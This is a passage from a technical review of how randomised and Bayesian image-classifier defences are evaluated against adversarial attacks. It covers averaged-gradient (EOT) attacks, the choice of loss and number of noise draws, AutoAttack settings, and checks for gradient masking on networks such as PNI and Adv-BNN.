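Such examples need conflicting points, meaning points from different classes within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If there are none, a deterministic classifier can achieve zero error under attack, and randomness cannot improve on it. When the attack is limited per pixel, randomness can help only if the data contain a ring of five or more points, odd in number, in which each point conflicts only with its two neighbours, or the complementary pattern, in which each point conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

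At a radius of 8/255, two photographs from different classes can conflict only if they match to within 16/255 in every pixel value, which should be very rare. The examples therefore prove that randomness can help, but they give little reason to expect that it will on CIFAR-10. Any gain there is more likely to come from offsetting the weaknesses of the networks that training can find, so it depends on how differently the individual draws fail.

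### Vanishing gradients under the exact posterior

The strongest theoretical claim for Bayesian networks concerns the gradient itself. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved a result that Carbone and colleagues had conjectured in 2020. In an idealised limit, the loss gradient averaged over the exact posterior is zero:

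$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x; w), y)\big] = 0.$$

The proof assumes that the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space and that the network fits them perfectly. Moving along the surface then leaves the loss unchanged, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to the surface. For each setting of the weights, another setting has the same loss and the opposite gradient in that direction. An infinitely wide network with a Gaussian prior behaves as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with convenient formulas. If the surface is also flat, these formulas show that the opposing gradients cancel on average, although any single network drawn from the posterior can still be easy to attack.

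Adversarial examples can exist even where the average gradient is zero. In the two-input network above, the two draws have opposite gradients in the $x_2$ direction when $x_2 = 0$, so an attacker who starts there can't tell from the average how to change $x_2$. With a standard logistic loss, though, the expected loss rises as $x_2$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the attacker can find a slope by starting from a random point. The network is vulnerable to changes in $x_2$ if it predicts from a single draw, but not if it averages its outputs, because $x_2$ has no effect on the average.

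The theorem also assumes unlimited data, infinite width and the exact posterior, none of which Adv-BNN has. Bortolussi and colleagues reported supporting results on MNIST, clothing images and a synthetic dataset. But a network that Feng and colleagues trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo failed almost completely under attack on MNIST.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

Training a network to work well with noise also teaches it to ignore the noise. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argued that this undermines defences that randomly transform the input. If the network gives the same output for every transformation, it has the same adversarial examples with the defence as without it.

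Their simplest example has one input and two equally common classes, with Gaussian values of variance 1 centred on $+1$ and $-1$. The best classifier takes the sign of the input. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1, so it also shifts the data. Training then moves the decision boundary to compensate for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining noise. These are the results of their formulas for a perturbation of up to 0.5 and noise of variance 1:

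| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, boundary retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measured robustness as in the third column. Noise raises it at first, but the gain shrinks with training and disappears with voting. They proved that this happens generally in their setting, and found on real images that robustness dropped when they fine-tuned a model on the defence's own transformations. In the last column, which covers all inputs, noise never improves robust accuracy in this example, because it causes more errors than it prevents. A later summary by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*,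 attributes the apparent robustness of these defences to such errors and contrasts it with the inherent robustness that adversarial training provides.

Part of the argument also applies to noise inside a network. A network is fully invariant if $f(x; w, z)$ is the same for every $z$, wherever the noise enters, and keeping the draw secret then gives no protection. Training pushes PNI toward invariance, either by shrinking the noise or by finding weights that make the output less sensitive to it. Adv-BNN keeps the most noise on weights that barely affect the loss, where the noise also disturbs an attacker least.

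The theorem itself does not apply to deep networks, because its classifier can learn only where to put a boundary. A deep network trained with noisy weights on attacked images may learn different features, and any benefit from better features would remain even if the network became invariant to the noise. The trade-off therefore limits what noise can contribute at test time, but it does not determine whether noise during training improves the weights.

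### Attackers who see only the outputs

The case for noise is stronger when the attacker has no access to the weights. Many query-only attacks change an image slightly and compare the class scores before and after. Noise in the scores can hide a small improvement, so the attacker needs more queries to find it. Sharad and Karame (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, found that carefully added randomness can work against attackers with limited knowledge without much loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues also accept that randomness hinders attackers who can make few queries.

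In July 2026, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh proposed a defence of this type in *Random Logit Scaling*. On each query, the defence multiplies all the logits, the scores from which the network computes its class probabilities, by one random positive number. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the gaps between scores vary from query to query. In their tests, attackers had up to 10,000 queries per image at a radius of 12.75/255. The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. NES estimates a gradient from score differences, and Square is the random search described earlier.

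| Defence | NES | Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% (347) | 100% (115) |
| Input noise, level 0.01 | 96.3% (528) | 89.8% (310) |
| Input noise, level 0.02 | 88.4% (927) | 79.0% (538) |
| Logit scaling, factor 0.5–10 | 79.4% (1,230) | 59.9% (735) |
| Logit scaling, factor 0.5–1,000 | 73.0% (1,389) | 43.1% (92) |

NES mostly still succeeded against input noise but needed more queries. The low average of 92 queries in the last row leaves out the images on which the attack failed, so it doesn't mean that the attack became efficient.

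An attacker can also repeat each query and average the scores. In a separate test with at most 1,000 Square steps, this raised success against input noise at level 0.01 from 56.8% with one query per step to 77.4% with five and 82.7% with ten. Dashtbani and colleagues summarised this as almost 80%. The average number of queries per success rose from 48 to 683 and then 1,829. Against logit scaling with a factor of 0.5–1,000, ten queries per step raised success only from 36.3% to 42.5%. Averaging may not be the best use of queries. Square succeeded against the same input noise on 89.8% of images in the main test, where it did not average but had the same 10,000-query limit as with ten queries per step.

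Logit scaling may also have a simpler weakness, which averaging does not exploit. The same random factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. In the threat model that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the attacker receives the scaled logits and could compute such ratios from a single query.

Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has no effect on attackers who use only the predicted label. Every adversarial example for the undefended network also still works, so the defence's high scores show that query-only attacks can be made to fail without removing any adversarial examples. The results Rakin and colleagues reported for PNI against query-only attacks are therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness.

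## Attacking with gradients averaged over the noise

The averaged-gradient attack combines the gradients from many noise draws before each change to the image. How well it works depends on the number of draws, the step size and the quantity being averaged.

### From printed turtles to random defences

The idea comes from attacks on physical objects. An image that fools a classifier often stops fooling it after a small rotation or a change of light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore maximised the expected log-probability of a chosen wrong class over a distribution of transformations, sampling new transformations at each step. This was the original form of expectation over transformation (EOT). On 1,000 ImageNet images, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of the randomly transformed versions on average. They also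 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

A random defence poses the same problem, except that the defender chooses the distribution. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) made this connection at about the same time in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, for networks that label every pixel of an image. Random JPEG compression and random blurring gave substantial protection against an ordinary attack. When the attack followed the sign of a gradient averaged over ten samples, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and random colour changes did not help at all.

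Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then applied EOT to two published random defences. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, switches off units at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of their activations. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used many steps, with ten random draws per step, and cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a radius of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255.

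The second defence randomly resizes and pads the image. Its inventors had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. Their attack was weak because the perturbation overfitted to the fixed set. Sampling new patterns at every step reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times it was tested on the image.

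### The estimator and the attack

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the expected loss, $J(x) = \mathbb{E}_z[L(f(x; w, z), y)]$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_x L(f(x; w, z), y)\big] \approx \hat g_T = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L\big(f(x; w, z_t), y\big).$$

The first equality swaps the gradient and the expectation, which is valid if the distribution of $z$ does not depend on $x$ and the gradients stay bounded. The second step replaces the expectation with an average over $T$ independent draws. The estimate is unbiased for any $T$, and its standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

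Weight noise meets the first condition. The size of PNI's activation noise depends on the image through $\sigma_l$, but the noise also meets the condition if it is written as $\alpha_l \sigma_l z$, with $z$ standard normal, and the gradient passes through $\sigma_l$. Activation pruning does not meet the condition, because the image affects which units the network drops. The exact gradient then has a second term, $\mathbb{E}_z[L\,\nabla_x \log p(z \mid x)]$, but the attack succeeded without it.

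With $K$ steps of size $a$ and $R$ restarts, the attack on one image runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Sample $T$ fresh noise draws, compute the loss gradient for each at the current image, and average them to get $\hat g_T$.
3. Update the image: $x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + a \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_T)\big)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has had $K$ updates.
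5. Run steps 1 to 4 from $R$ different starting points, which gives $R$ candidate images.
6. Estimate how often the network mislabels each candidate, using new draws, and keep the worst one.
7. Score the network on that image with another set of new draws, under the chosen scoring rule.

Steps 6 and 7 need separate noise draws because the worst of several noisy estimates is partly the worst by chance. Reusing the draws from step 6 would make the attack look stronger than it is. A single misclassification may also be due to chance, so the attack should continue until it finds an image that the network misclassifies often, whereas on a deterministic network it can stop at the first misclassification.

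If the noise is on activations, $T$ copies of the image can go through the network as one batch, each with its own noise. Weight noise usually needs $T$ separate passes.

In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) proposed this attack against Adv-BNN and called it averaged PGD, using 150 steps and 40 prediction draws. The attack lowered Adv-BNN's measured accuracy, and averaging later lowered PNI's as well.

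### Why a fresh draw at each step is not enough

Liu and colleagues argued that sampling new weights at every PGD step was enough, because the noise would cancel over many steps by the law of large numbers. They said that Athalye and colleagues recommend this approach, but Athalye and colleagues' own attack on activation pruning averaged ten draws within each step.

The argument is sound for ordinary stochastic gradient ascent, which moves in proportion to the gradient and reduces its step size over time. The appendix to the Adv-BNN paper presents the attack in this form. The PGD update in the main text instead uses only the sign of each gradient and a fixed step size. Each step therefore moves a pixel equally far whether its gradient is weak or strong, and a step in the wrong direction cancels a correct one.

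A simplified example shows the effect. Take one colour value of one pixel, and suppose its gradient varies between draws as a Gaussian whose mean is positive and equal to 0.2 of its standard deviation. The attacker should push this value up to the edge of the allowed range. The average of $T$ draws has the correct sign with probability

$$p = \Phi(0.2\sqrt T),$$

which is 58% for one draw and 84% for 25.

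With steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, the value follows a random walk over nine positions. In the long run, each position is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as the one a step below it. This ratio is 1.38 with one draw and 5.3 with 25. The last column of the table gives the walk's long-run average position as a share of the radius.

| Draws per step | Step size | Correct sign | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
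| 1 | 2/255 | 58% | 47% |
| 25 | 2/255 | 84% | 94% |
| 1 | 1/255 | 58% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.25/255 | 58% | 92% |

The single-draw attack achieves less than half of the possible change, however long it runs. It settles within a few dozen steps and then fluctuates around the same average. This example is only an illustration, because it keeps the mean gradient constant as the image changes, unlike a real network. Still, an attack stalling well short of the best perturbation could explain why Adv-BNN's accuracy plateaus between 20 and 1,000 PGD steps.

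Smaller steps also help, as the last two rows show, because many small steps average the noise over time. They don't save much computation. With one draw and steps of 0.25/255, the value takes about 200 steps on average to move from the centre to the edge, or 200 gradients. With 25 draws and steps of 2/255, it takes about six steps, or 150 gradients.

Small steps fail if the noise is lopsided. Suppose the gradient is $-1$ on 60% of draws and $+4$ on the other 40%. Its mean is $+1$, so the attack should increase the input value. But most draws are negative, so an attack that uses a single draw per step drifts to the wrong edge of the allowed range at any step size. The average of 25 draws has the correct sign 97% of the time. The attack must average the gradients before taking the sign.

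The sign of the gradient seems to be worth keeping, even though dropping it would avoid the problem. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that signed gradients gave much stronger attacks on a defence that applies a random series of image transformations. They averaged gradients over draws within each step and used momentum to combine information across steps. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defended network had 89.0% clean accuracy. At a radius of 16/255, the standard EOT attack lowered this to 70.8%, and their best attack lowered it to 6.3%.

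The difference came from adding momentum, changing the loss, and giving more weight to gradients that pass through a residual network's skip connections. Without momentum, the attack lowered accuracy only to 51%. With momentum but the original loss, it lowered accuracy to 23%, but much more slowly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the gap was far smaller, with 33.8% accuracy under the standard attack and 29.9% under the best one. Averaging over draws therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack, and the effect of the other choices varies greatly between settings.

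### Average loss or loss of the average

The derivation above assumed that the attacker wants to raise the average of the losses. A network that averages its predictions suggests another objective, the loss of the average prediction. With cross-entropy, and $p_z$ for the probability of the true class under draw $z$, the two are

$$J_1(x) = \mathbb{E}_z[-\log p_z], \qquad J_2(x) = -\log \mathbb{E}_z[p_z].$$

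Feng and colleagues recommend $J_2$ and note that averaging the gradients of the separate losses gives a weaker attack when the loss is convex. This is because Jensen's inequality makes $J_1$ an upper bound on $J_2$, as in random self-ensemble, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds.

Consider two draws that give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The network is right on the first and already badly wrong on the second. The gradients of the two objectives are

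$$\nabla J_1 = -\frac1T\sum_t \frac{\nabla p_t}{p_t}, \qquad \nabla J_2 = -\frac{\sum_t \nabla p_t}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

$J_1$ weights a change in each probability by $1/p_t$, so the draw that is already fooled counts 90 times as much as the other, whereas in $J_2$ the two count equally. Suppose the attacker can lower either the first probability from 0.9 to 0.3 or the second from 0.01 to 0.001. Lowering the first raises $J_1$ by only 0.55 and lowering the second raises it by 1.15, so an attack that maximizes $J_1$ lowers the second. This barely changes the average probability, which falls from 0.455 to 0.4505, while lowering the first would reduce it to 0.155.

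The factor of 90 is smaller in practice, because the probability of a very confident draw changes little when the logits change. If weight is measured by the gap between the logits in a two-class problem, $J_1$ puts 9.9 times as much weight on the fooled draw as on the other draw, while $J_2$ puts 9.1 times as much on the other draw as on the fooled one.

Switching from $J_1$ to $J_2$ takes almost no extra computation. Since $-\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla L_t$, the attacker can compute the usual loss gradient for each draw, multiply it by $p_t$, and add up the results. This sum has the same sign as the estimated gradient of $J_2$. With $T = 1$ the two objectives have the same gradient, so a single-draw attack follows $J_1$ on average, even if its steps are tiny. This is another problem for the law-of-large-numbers argument, because Adv-BNN averages the predicted probabilities, and $J_1$ is the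 wrong objective for that prediction rule.

Which objective fits depends on how the network answers.

- If the network averages its predictions over $m$ draws, $J_2$ matches the rule directly.
- If it answers from one draw, the score depends on the share of draws that fail. $J_1$ has the right form, an average over separate draws, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few badly fooled draws can dominate it. Lowering the average true-class probability avoids this, and it is equivalent to raising $J_2$.
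- If the attacker may try repeatedly against fresh draws, the best image is still the one with the highest chance of failure on each try. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this rule to need a very different attack, but independent attempts leave the goal unchanged.

$J_2$ is therefore the better default, though neither objective is exactly the error rate. An evaluator can run both and keep the more damaging image for each test input.

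A third option is to average the logits before computing the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues compared four attacks with different numbers of PGD steps and draws. The average of cross-entropy losses was the weakest, the cross-entropy of the average probability was better, and two losses computed from average logits were the strongest throughout. One of these is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. For a given wrong class, this loss is linear in the logits, so averaging the losses gives the same result as averaging the logits first. It also had the least noisy gradients of the losses they measured. Average logits do not correspond exactly to a network that averages probabilities, because one draw with very large logits can dominate the average. The evaluator should therefore still score the final image under the network's own rule.

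### Choosing the number of draws

The attack needs $T \times K \times R$ gradient computations per image. With $T = 25$, $K = 10$ and $R = 5$, that is 1,250, compared with 10 for a single run of ordinary ten-step PGD. The full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take 12.5 million, about as many as 23 epochs of training Adv-BNN. Testing on 1,000 images takes a tenth of the computation and leaves a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network that takes ten times as long to attack as another is no more robust if it fails just as often.

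Published values of $T$ vary widely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested 1, 5 and 10 draws in an attack that crafts images on one model and uses them against others. Five draws raised the success rate substantially over one. Ten added little and took much longer, so five became the default. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) averaged 40 gradients per step to attack a defence that randomly removes pixels.

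*DRIFT* (2025) reports results for another random defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws, and accuracy fell with each increase. Going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points at a radius of 1/255, but by 6.3 points at the standard radius of 8/255, where the total drop from 5 to 20 draws was about 19 points. A researcher who checked for a plateau at 1/255 and then used ten draws at 8/255 would have overstated robustness by at least six points.

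The toy example suggests why no single number of draws works everywhere. If the mean gradient for a pixel value is a fraction $s$ of the gradient's standard deviation, it takes $1/s^2$ draws to get the sign right 84% of the time: 4 draws for $s = 0.5$, 25 for $s = 0.2$ and 100 for $s = 0.1$. If the gradient noise is similar for all pixel values, those with the largest effect on the loss need the fewest draws, so the first few draws help most and later ones correct the signs for values that matter less.

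Before running a full attack, an evaluator can check the noise level with little compute by taking two separate averages of $T$ draws at the same image and counting how many signs agree. Agreement near 50% means that the estimate is almost pure noise. In the toy example, agreement would be 51% with one draw and 73% with 25. Sitawarin and colleagues used a related measure, the share of signs that match between single gradients and their mean, and found that it correlated closely with the variance.

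The final test is accuracy under the attack itself.

1. Fix the images, the radius, the objective, the step size and the scoring rule.
2. Run the attack with $T = 1, 5, 10, 20, 40$ and so on, and score each run on new draws.
3. Repeat one setting with different random seeds to see how much accuracy varies by chance.
4. Stop when two successive doublings of $T$ change accuracy by no more than that.
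5. At the final $T$, double the number of steps and halve the step size. If accuracy falls again, return to step 2 with the new settings.
6. Publish accuracy for every $T$, together with $K$, $R$, the step size and $m$.

The number of draws used for scoring can be chosen separately from the number used in the attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies a defence that refines images with an energy-based model, argues for testing the averaged classifier with enough draws to make its answer stable. It uses 150, whereas attackers and defenders had typically evaluated such classifiers with one draw or with the 10 to 30 used in the attack. With too few draws, an attack may count as successful because of an unlucky sample.

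A plateau in $T$ shows only that more draws won't improve this particular attack. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reports very similar results with 5 and 10 draws for a classifier that randomly refines its input once, so its main tests used 5. The reported accuracy at 8/255 was 41.8%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later reduced it to 8.2% by attacking the version without refinement, with no averaging, and testing the resulting images on the version with random refinement. The original attack was therefore weak for some reason other than the number of draws.

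### AutoAttack for random networks

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and adapted it for random classifiers. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant.

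For random networks, Croce and Hein made these changes:

- Both versions of Auto-PGD average 20 gradients at every step.
- Square, the random search, accepts a change only if it improves the attack's objective on average over 20 passes. It runs for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 to save time.
- They left out the fourth attack, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It returns images right at the class boundary, where a little noise can restore the correct answer.
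- They scored each image over five runs and kept the attack that did best on average.

In all nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy under this version was 5.9 to 37.7 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was its strongest attack. With 100 steps and 20 noise draws per step, the two gradient attacks together need 4,000 gradients per image.

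Reducing the step size helps when the gradient is noisy, as the toy example showed. But Auto-PGD uses the measured loss to decide when to halve the step and which image is best, and a high loss may be due to a lucky random draw.

Sitawarin and colleagues found the adapted attack much less reliable. They tested the standard set of attacks with averaging over ten draws, and the software's "random" mode, which runs only the two versions of Auto-PGD with 20 draws.

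| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack, standard set with averaging | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary EOT attack | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their best attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the random mode left accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. That saves time on a deterministic network, but on a random one it returns images that the network may have misclassified only by chance. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because accuracy was still 77.3% when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as broken if the network misclassified it even once during the standard attack.

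Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and for random networks it is only a minimum test. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is good evidence of weakness, but a claim of robustness also needs support from an attack designed for the particular network.

The 20-draw setting is still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) tested a network of coupled oscillators that start from random states. It used no adversarial training and reported 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the random mode of AutoAttack with 20 draws. Under PGD with five draws per step and five restarts, accuracy fell from 79.8% at 10 steps to 76.1% at 100, slightly below the AutoAttack figure despite fewer draws.

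Habibi and colleagues also tested the oscillator network on adversarial images made against an ordinary ResNet-50, without using the oscillator network's gradients. These images reduced the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.6%, six points below the AutoAttack result, so the 20-draw attack had missed adversarial examples that a simpler attack on a different network found. Habibi and colleagues acknowledged that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the accuracy further.

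## Checking that the attack works

An averaged-gradient attack can stop improving as $T$ grows and still miss most of the adversarial examples, so an evaluator also has to test the attack itself. The PNI and Adv-BNN papers both report such tests and conclude that their attacks were sound, but most of those tests can't detect the specific harm that noise does to a gradient.

### The five warning signs

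Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
2. A black-box attack, which does not use the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the radius, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
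5. A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

A working attack should produce none of these results. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case of masking.

### The checks on PNI and Adv-BNN

Rakin and colleagues checked PNI against the list and reported that it passed every item. On the first item, ResNet-20 with weight noise had 54.48% accuracy under FGSM and 45.94% under seven-step PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger.

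For the second sign, Rakin and colleagues ran two black-box tests on ResNet-18. In the transfer test, they trained one network with ordinary adversarial training and another with PNI, then attacked each with images made against the other. The PNI network with weight noise kept 75.13% accuracy and the ordinary one 75.23%. Images made with noisy gradients thus transferred about as well as the others, which they took as evidence that noise does not weaken the attack. This is a coarse measure of gradient quality, because a transferred image works only if it exploits a weakness that both networks share.

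The other test used ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from changes in the network's output scores. On 200 test images, ZOO succeeded 57.72% of the time against weight noise, 69.61% against noise on layer outputs and 50.00% against both together, compared with almost 80% against adversarial training alone. Rakin and colleagues gave no perturbation limit for this test, so these rates can't be compared with accuracy under PGD.

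As with other query-only attacks, noise could lower ZOO's success without removing any adversarial examples. To estimate the derivative for one pixel value, the attack changes that value by a small amount $h$ in each direction and computes

$$\frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ selects the pixel value. If the loss varies between draws with standard deviation $s$, the estimate has an error with standard deviation $s/(\sqrt2\,h)$. For $s = 0.01$ and $h = 0.001$ this is about 7, which would hide any much smaller derivative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* names randomised models as the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. When noise harms both the black-box and the white-box attack, comparing them reveals little.

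To check for the third and fifth signs, Rakin and colleagues raised the radius from 0 to 1, the full pixel range. Accuracy fell to 0% as the radius grew. They did not run the random sampling test for the fourth sign. They argued that it matters only if gradient attacks find no adversarial examples, and that PGD does break PNI at larger radii. But the test applies to images that survive PGD at the claimed radius, and 45.94% of the test images did.

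They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps, reasoning that enough steps should eventually break PNI if it depended on misleading single-draw gradients. Accuracy levelled off at about 40 steps and stayed above that of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues ran their 1,000-step attack on Adv-BNN for a similar reason, after other researchers had weakened a different defence by increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100. Neither plateau is reassuring, because a single-draw attack can stall no matter how many steps it runs.

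Adv-BNN's transfer test has a related problem. It compares the accuracy lost to borrowed images with the accuracy lost to a direct attack, and for Adv-BNN the direct attack uses single draws. At a radius of 0.035, that attack lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.7% to 45.4%, so a transfer fraction of 0.55, typical of the robust networks in the test, would correspond to about 61% accuracy on borrowed images. The single-draw attack therefore lowers accuracy more than borrowed images do, but a much stronger attack on Adv-BNN could still exist. The Adv-BNN experiments did not test the third sign, because their largest radius was 0.07, where CIFAR-10 accuracy was still 18.6%.

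### Why noisy gradients pass

The one-pixel example from the previous section can be put through the same checks. A single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, and the attacker wants to push the value to the edge of the allowed range. With steps of 2/255 for the iterative attacks, the average movement in the harmful direction is:

| Attack | Radius | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 8/255 | 0 |
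| One full-size step, one draw | 8/255 | 1.3/255 |
| Many steps, one draw each | 8/255 | 3.8/255 |
| Many steps, 25 draws each | 8/255 | 7.5/255 |
| Many steps, one draw each | 16/255 | 10.8/255 |

The single-draw iterative attack moves the value only half as far as it could with averaging over draws, but comparisons with other attacks and larger radii don't reveal this weakness. The attack beats the one-step attack and random sampling, it improves when the radius doubles, and with no limit on the radius the value would keep drifting in the harmful direction.

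The five signs work well for detecting gradients that are missing or point the wrong way. A noisy gradient is correct on average, so attacks that follow it make some progress and beat the weak alternatives on the list. Comparing an attack that uses one draw per step with one that uses 25 exposes the problem, but the list does not include this comparison. Popovic and colleagues later used PNI as a counterexample to the idea that passing all five checks is enough.

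Random sampling can also produce false adversarial examples on a random network. If the network mislabels a clean image on one draw in 1,000, 100,000 samples will produce about 100 errors even if the perturbations have no effect. An evaluator should therefore retest any apparent adversarial example on new draws.

### Switching the noise off

The PNI paper reports a more revealing test, in which Rakin and colleagues switched off the noise in their trained networks and ran PGD again. Without noise, PGD has an exact gradient. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under seven-step PGD for networks trained with weight noise, with the baseline in the second column. The last three rows are ResNet-20s with more channels per layer.

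| Network | Adversarial training | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, 2× | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4× | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

Six of the seven networks fell below their baselines in accuracy under attack. The exception, ResNet-56, kept 1.5 points of its 6.2-point gain. In the paper's more precise comparison of noise placements on ResNet-20, one placement dropped to 31.45% and the other five to between 33.2% and 34.9%, against 39.14% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy barely changed, and with weight noise it rose slightly, from 84.89% to 85.48%.

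Rakin and colleagues asked whether PNI's improvement came mainly from randomness weakening the attack. They concluded that it did not, citing the five signs and the plateau at 100 steps. They attributed the gain to regularisation, meaning that noise during training prevents overfitting. They also pointed out that the drop shrinks in larger networks, from 14.3 points for the standard ResNet-20 to 5.3 for the widest version.

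The benefit of regularisation should remain in the weights after training. Dropout, which Rakin and colleagues compared with PNI, switches off random units during training, but users normally disable it at test time and keep the improvement. Most of the PNI networks became less robust than ordinary adversarially trained ones when the noise was removed, so any gain from PNI in those networks depends on noise being present during the attack.

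Switching off the noise does not prove that the robustness gain is false, because it also changes the network. In one ResNet-20 layer, the noise was equal to 77% of the spread of the weights, and the later layers learned to work with the resulting activations. The average over many draws of the noise could be more robust than the network without noise. An evaluator has to attack the noisy network with a better gradient to find out.

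### Borrowing gradients from the noise-free network

An attack can take its gradient from the noise-free network. The clearest example is stochastic activation pruning. Athalye and colleagues seemed to reduce this defence's accuracy to 0% by averaging ten gradients per step. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that this attack had run on a faulty copy of the defence.

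The original defence averages its output over many runs, but the copy used only one. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, the copy had to sample twice as many units per layer as the original, which left it with less randomness. Carlini, who wrote the copy, took responsibility for the error. He and Dhillon said that needing a different setting should have alerted them to it.

The averaged-gradient attack made a correct version of the pruned network output a chosen wrong class less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps at a radius of 0.031. Adversarial images made against the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time on the pruned network, although the attack that produced them took no account of the defence. This was the second warning sign, and it appeared because the source network was very close to the target.

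Dhillon and Carlini then combined the two approaches. At each step, they ran the pruned network forward but computed the gradient as if no units had been dropped. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deliberately uses a slightly wrong gradient, and they warned that it often makes attacks worse.

The equivalent source network for PNI has every $\alpha$ set to zero, and for Adv-BNN it has every weight set to its mean $\mu$. Both Rakin et al. and Liu et al. transferred images only between separately trained networks. The noise-free copy may resemble the defended network less closely for these defences than for activation pruning, which adds randomness to an already trained network. Still, the test takes little more computation than ordinary PGD.

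### Faults in the code behind Bayesian robustness claims

Some attacks fail because of simple programming errors. Feng and colleagues examined the papers they knew of that claimed BNNs could resist or detect adversarial examples without adversarial training. They included only papers that had public code and that nobody had refuted. All the results they examined depended on faulty tests.

Every paper made the mistake of applying softmax twice. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it before computing the loss. But a BNN has already applied it so that it can average the probabilities over its weight draws. The second softmax flattens these averages. With ten classes, a probability of 100% becomes 23%, and the loss can vary only between 1.46 and 2.46 instead of rising from zero without limit. According to Feng and colleagues, this weakens the attack.

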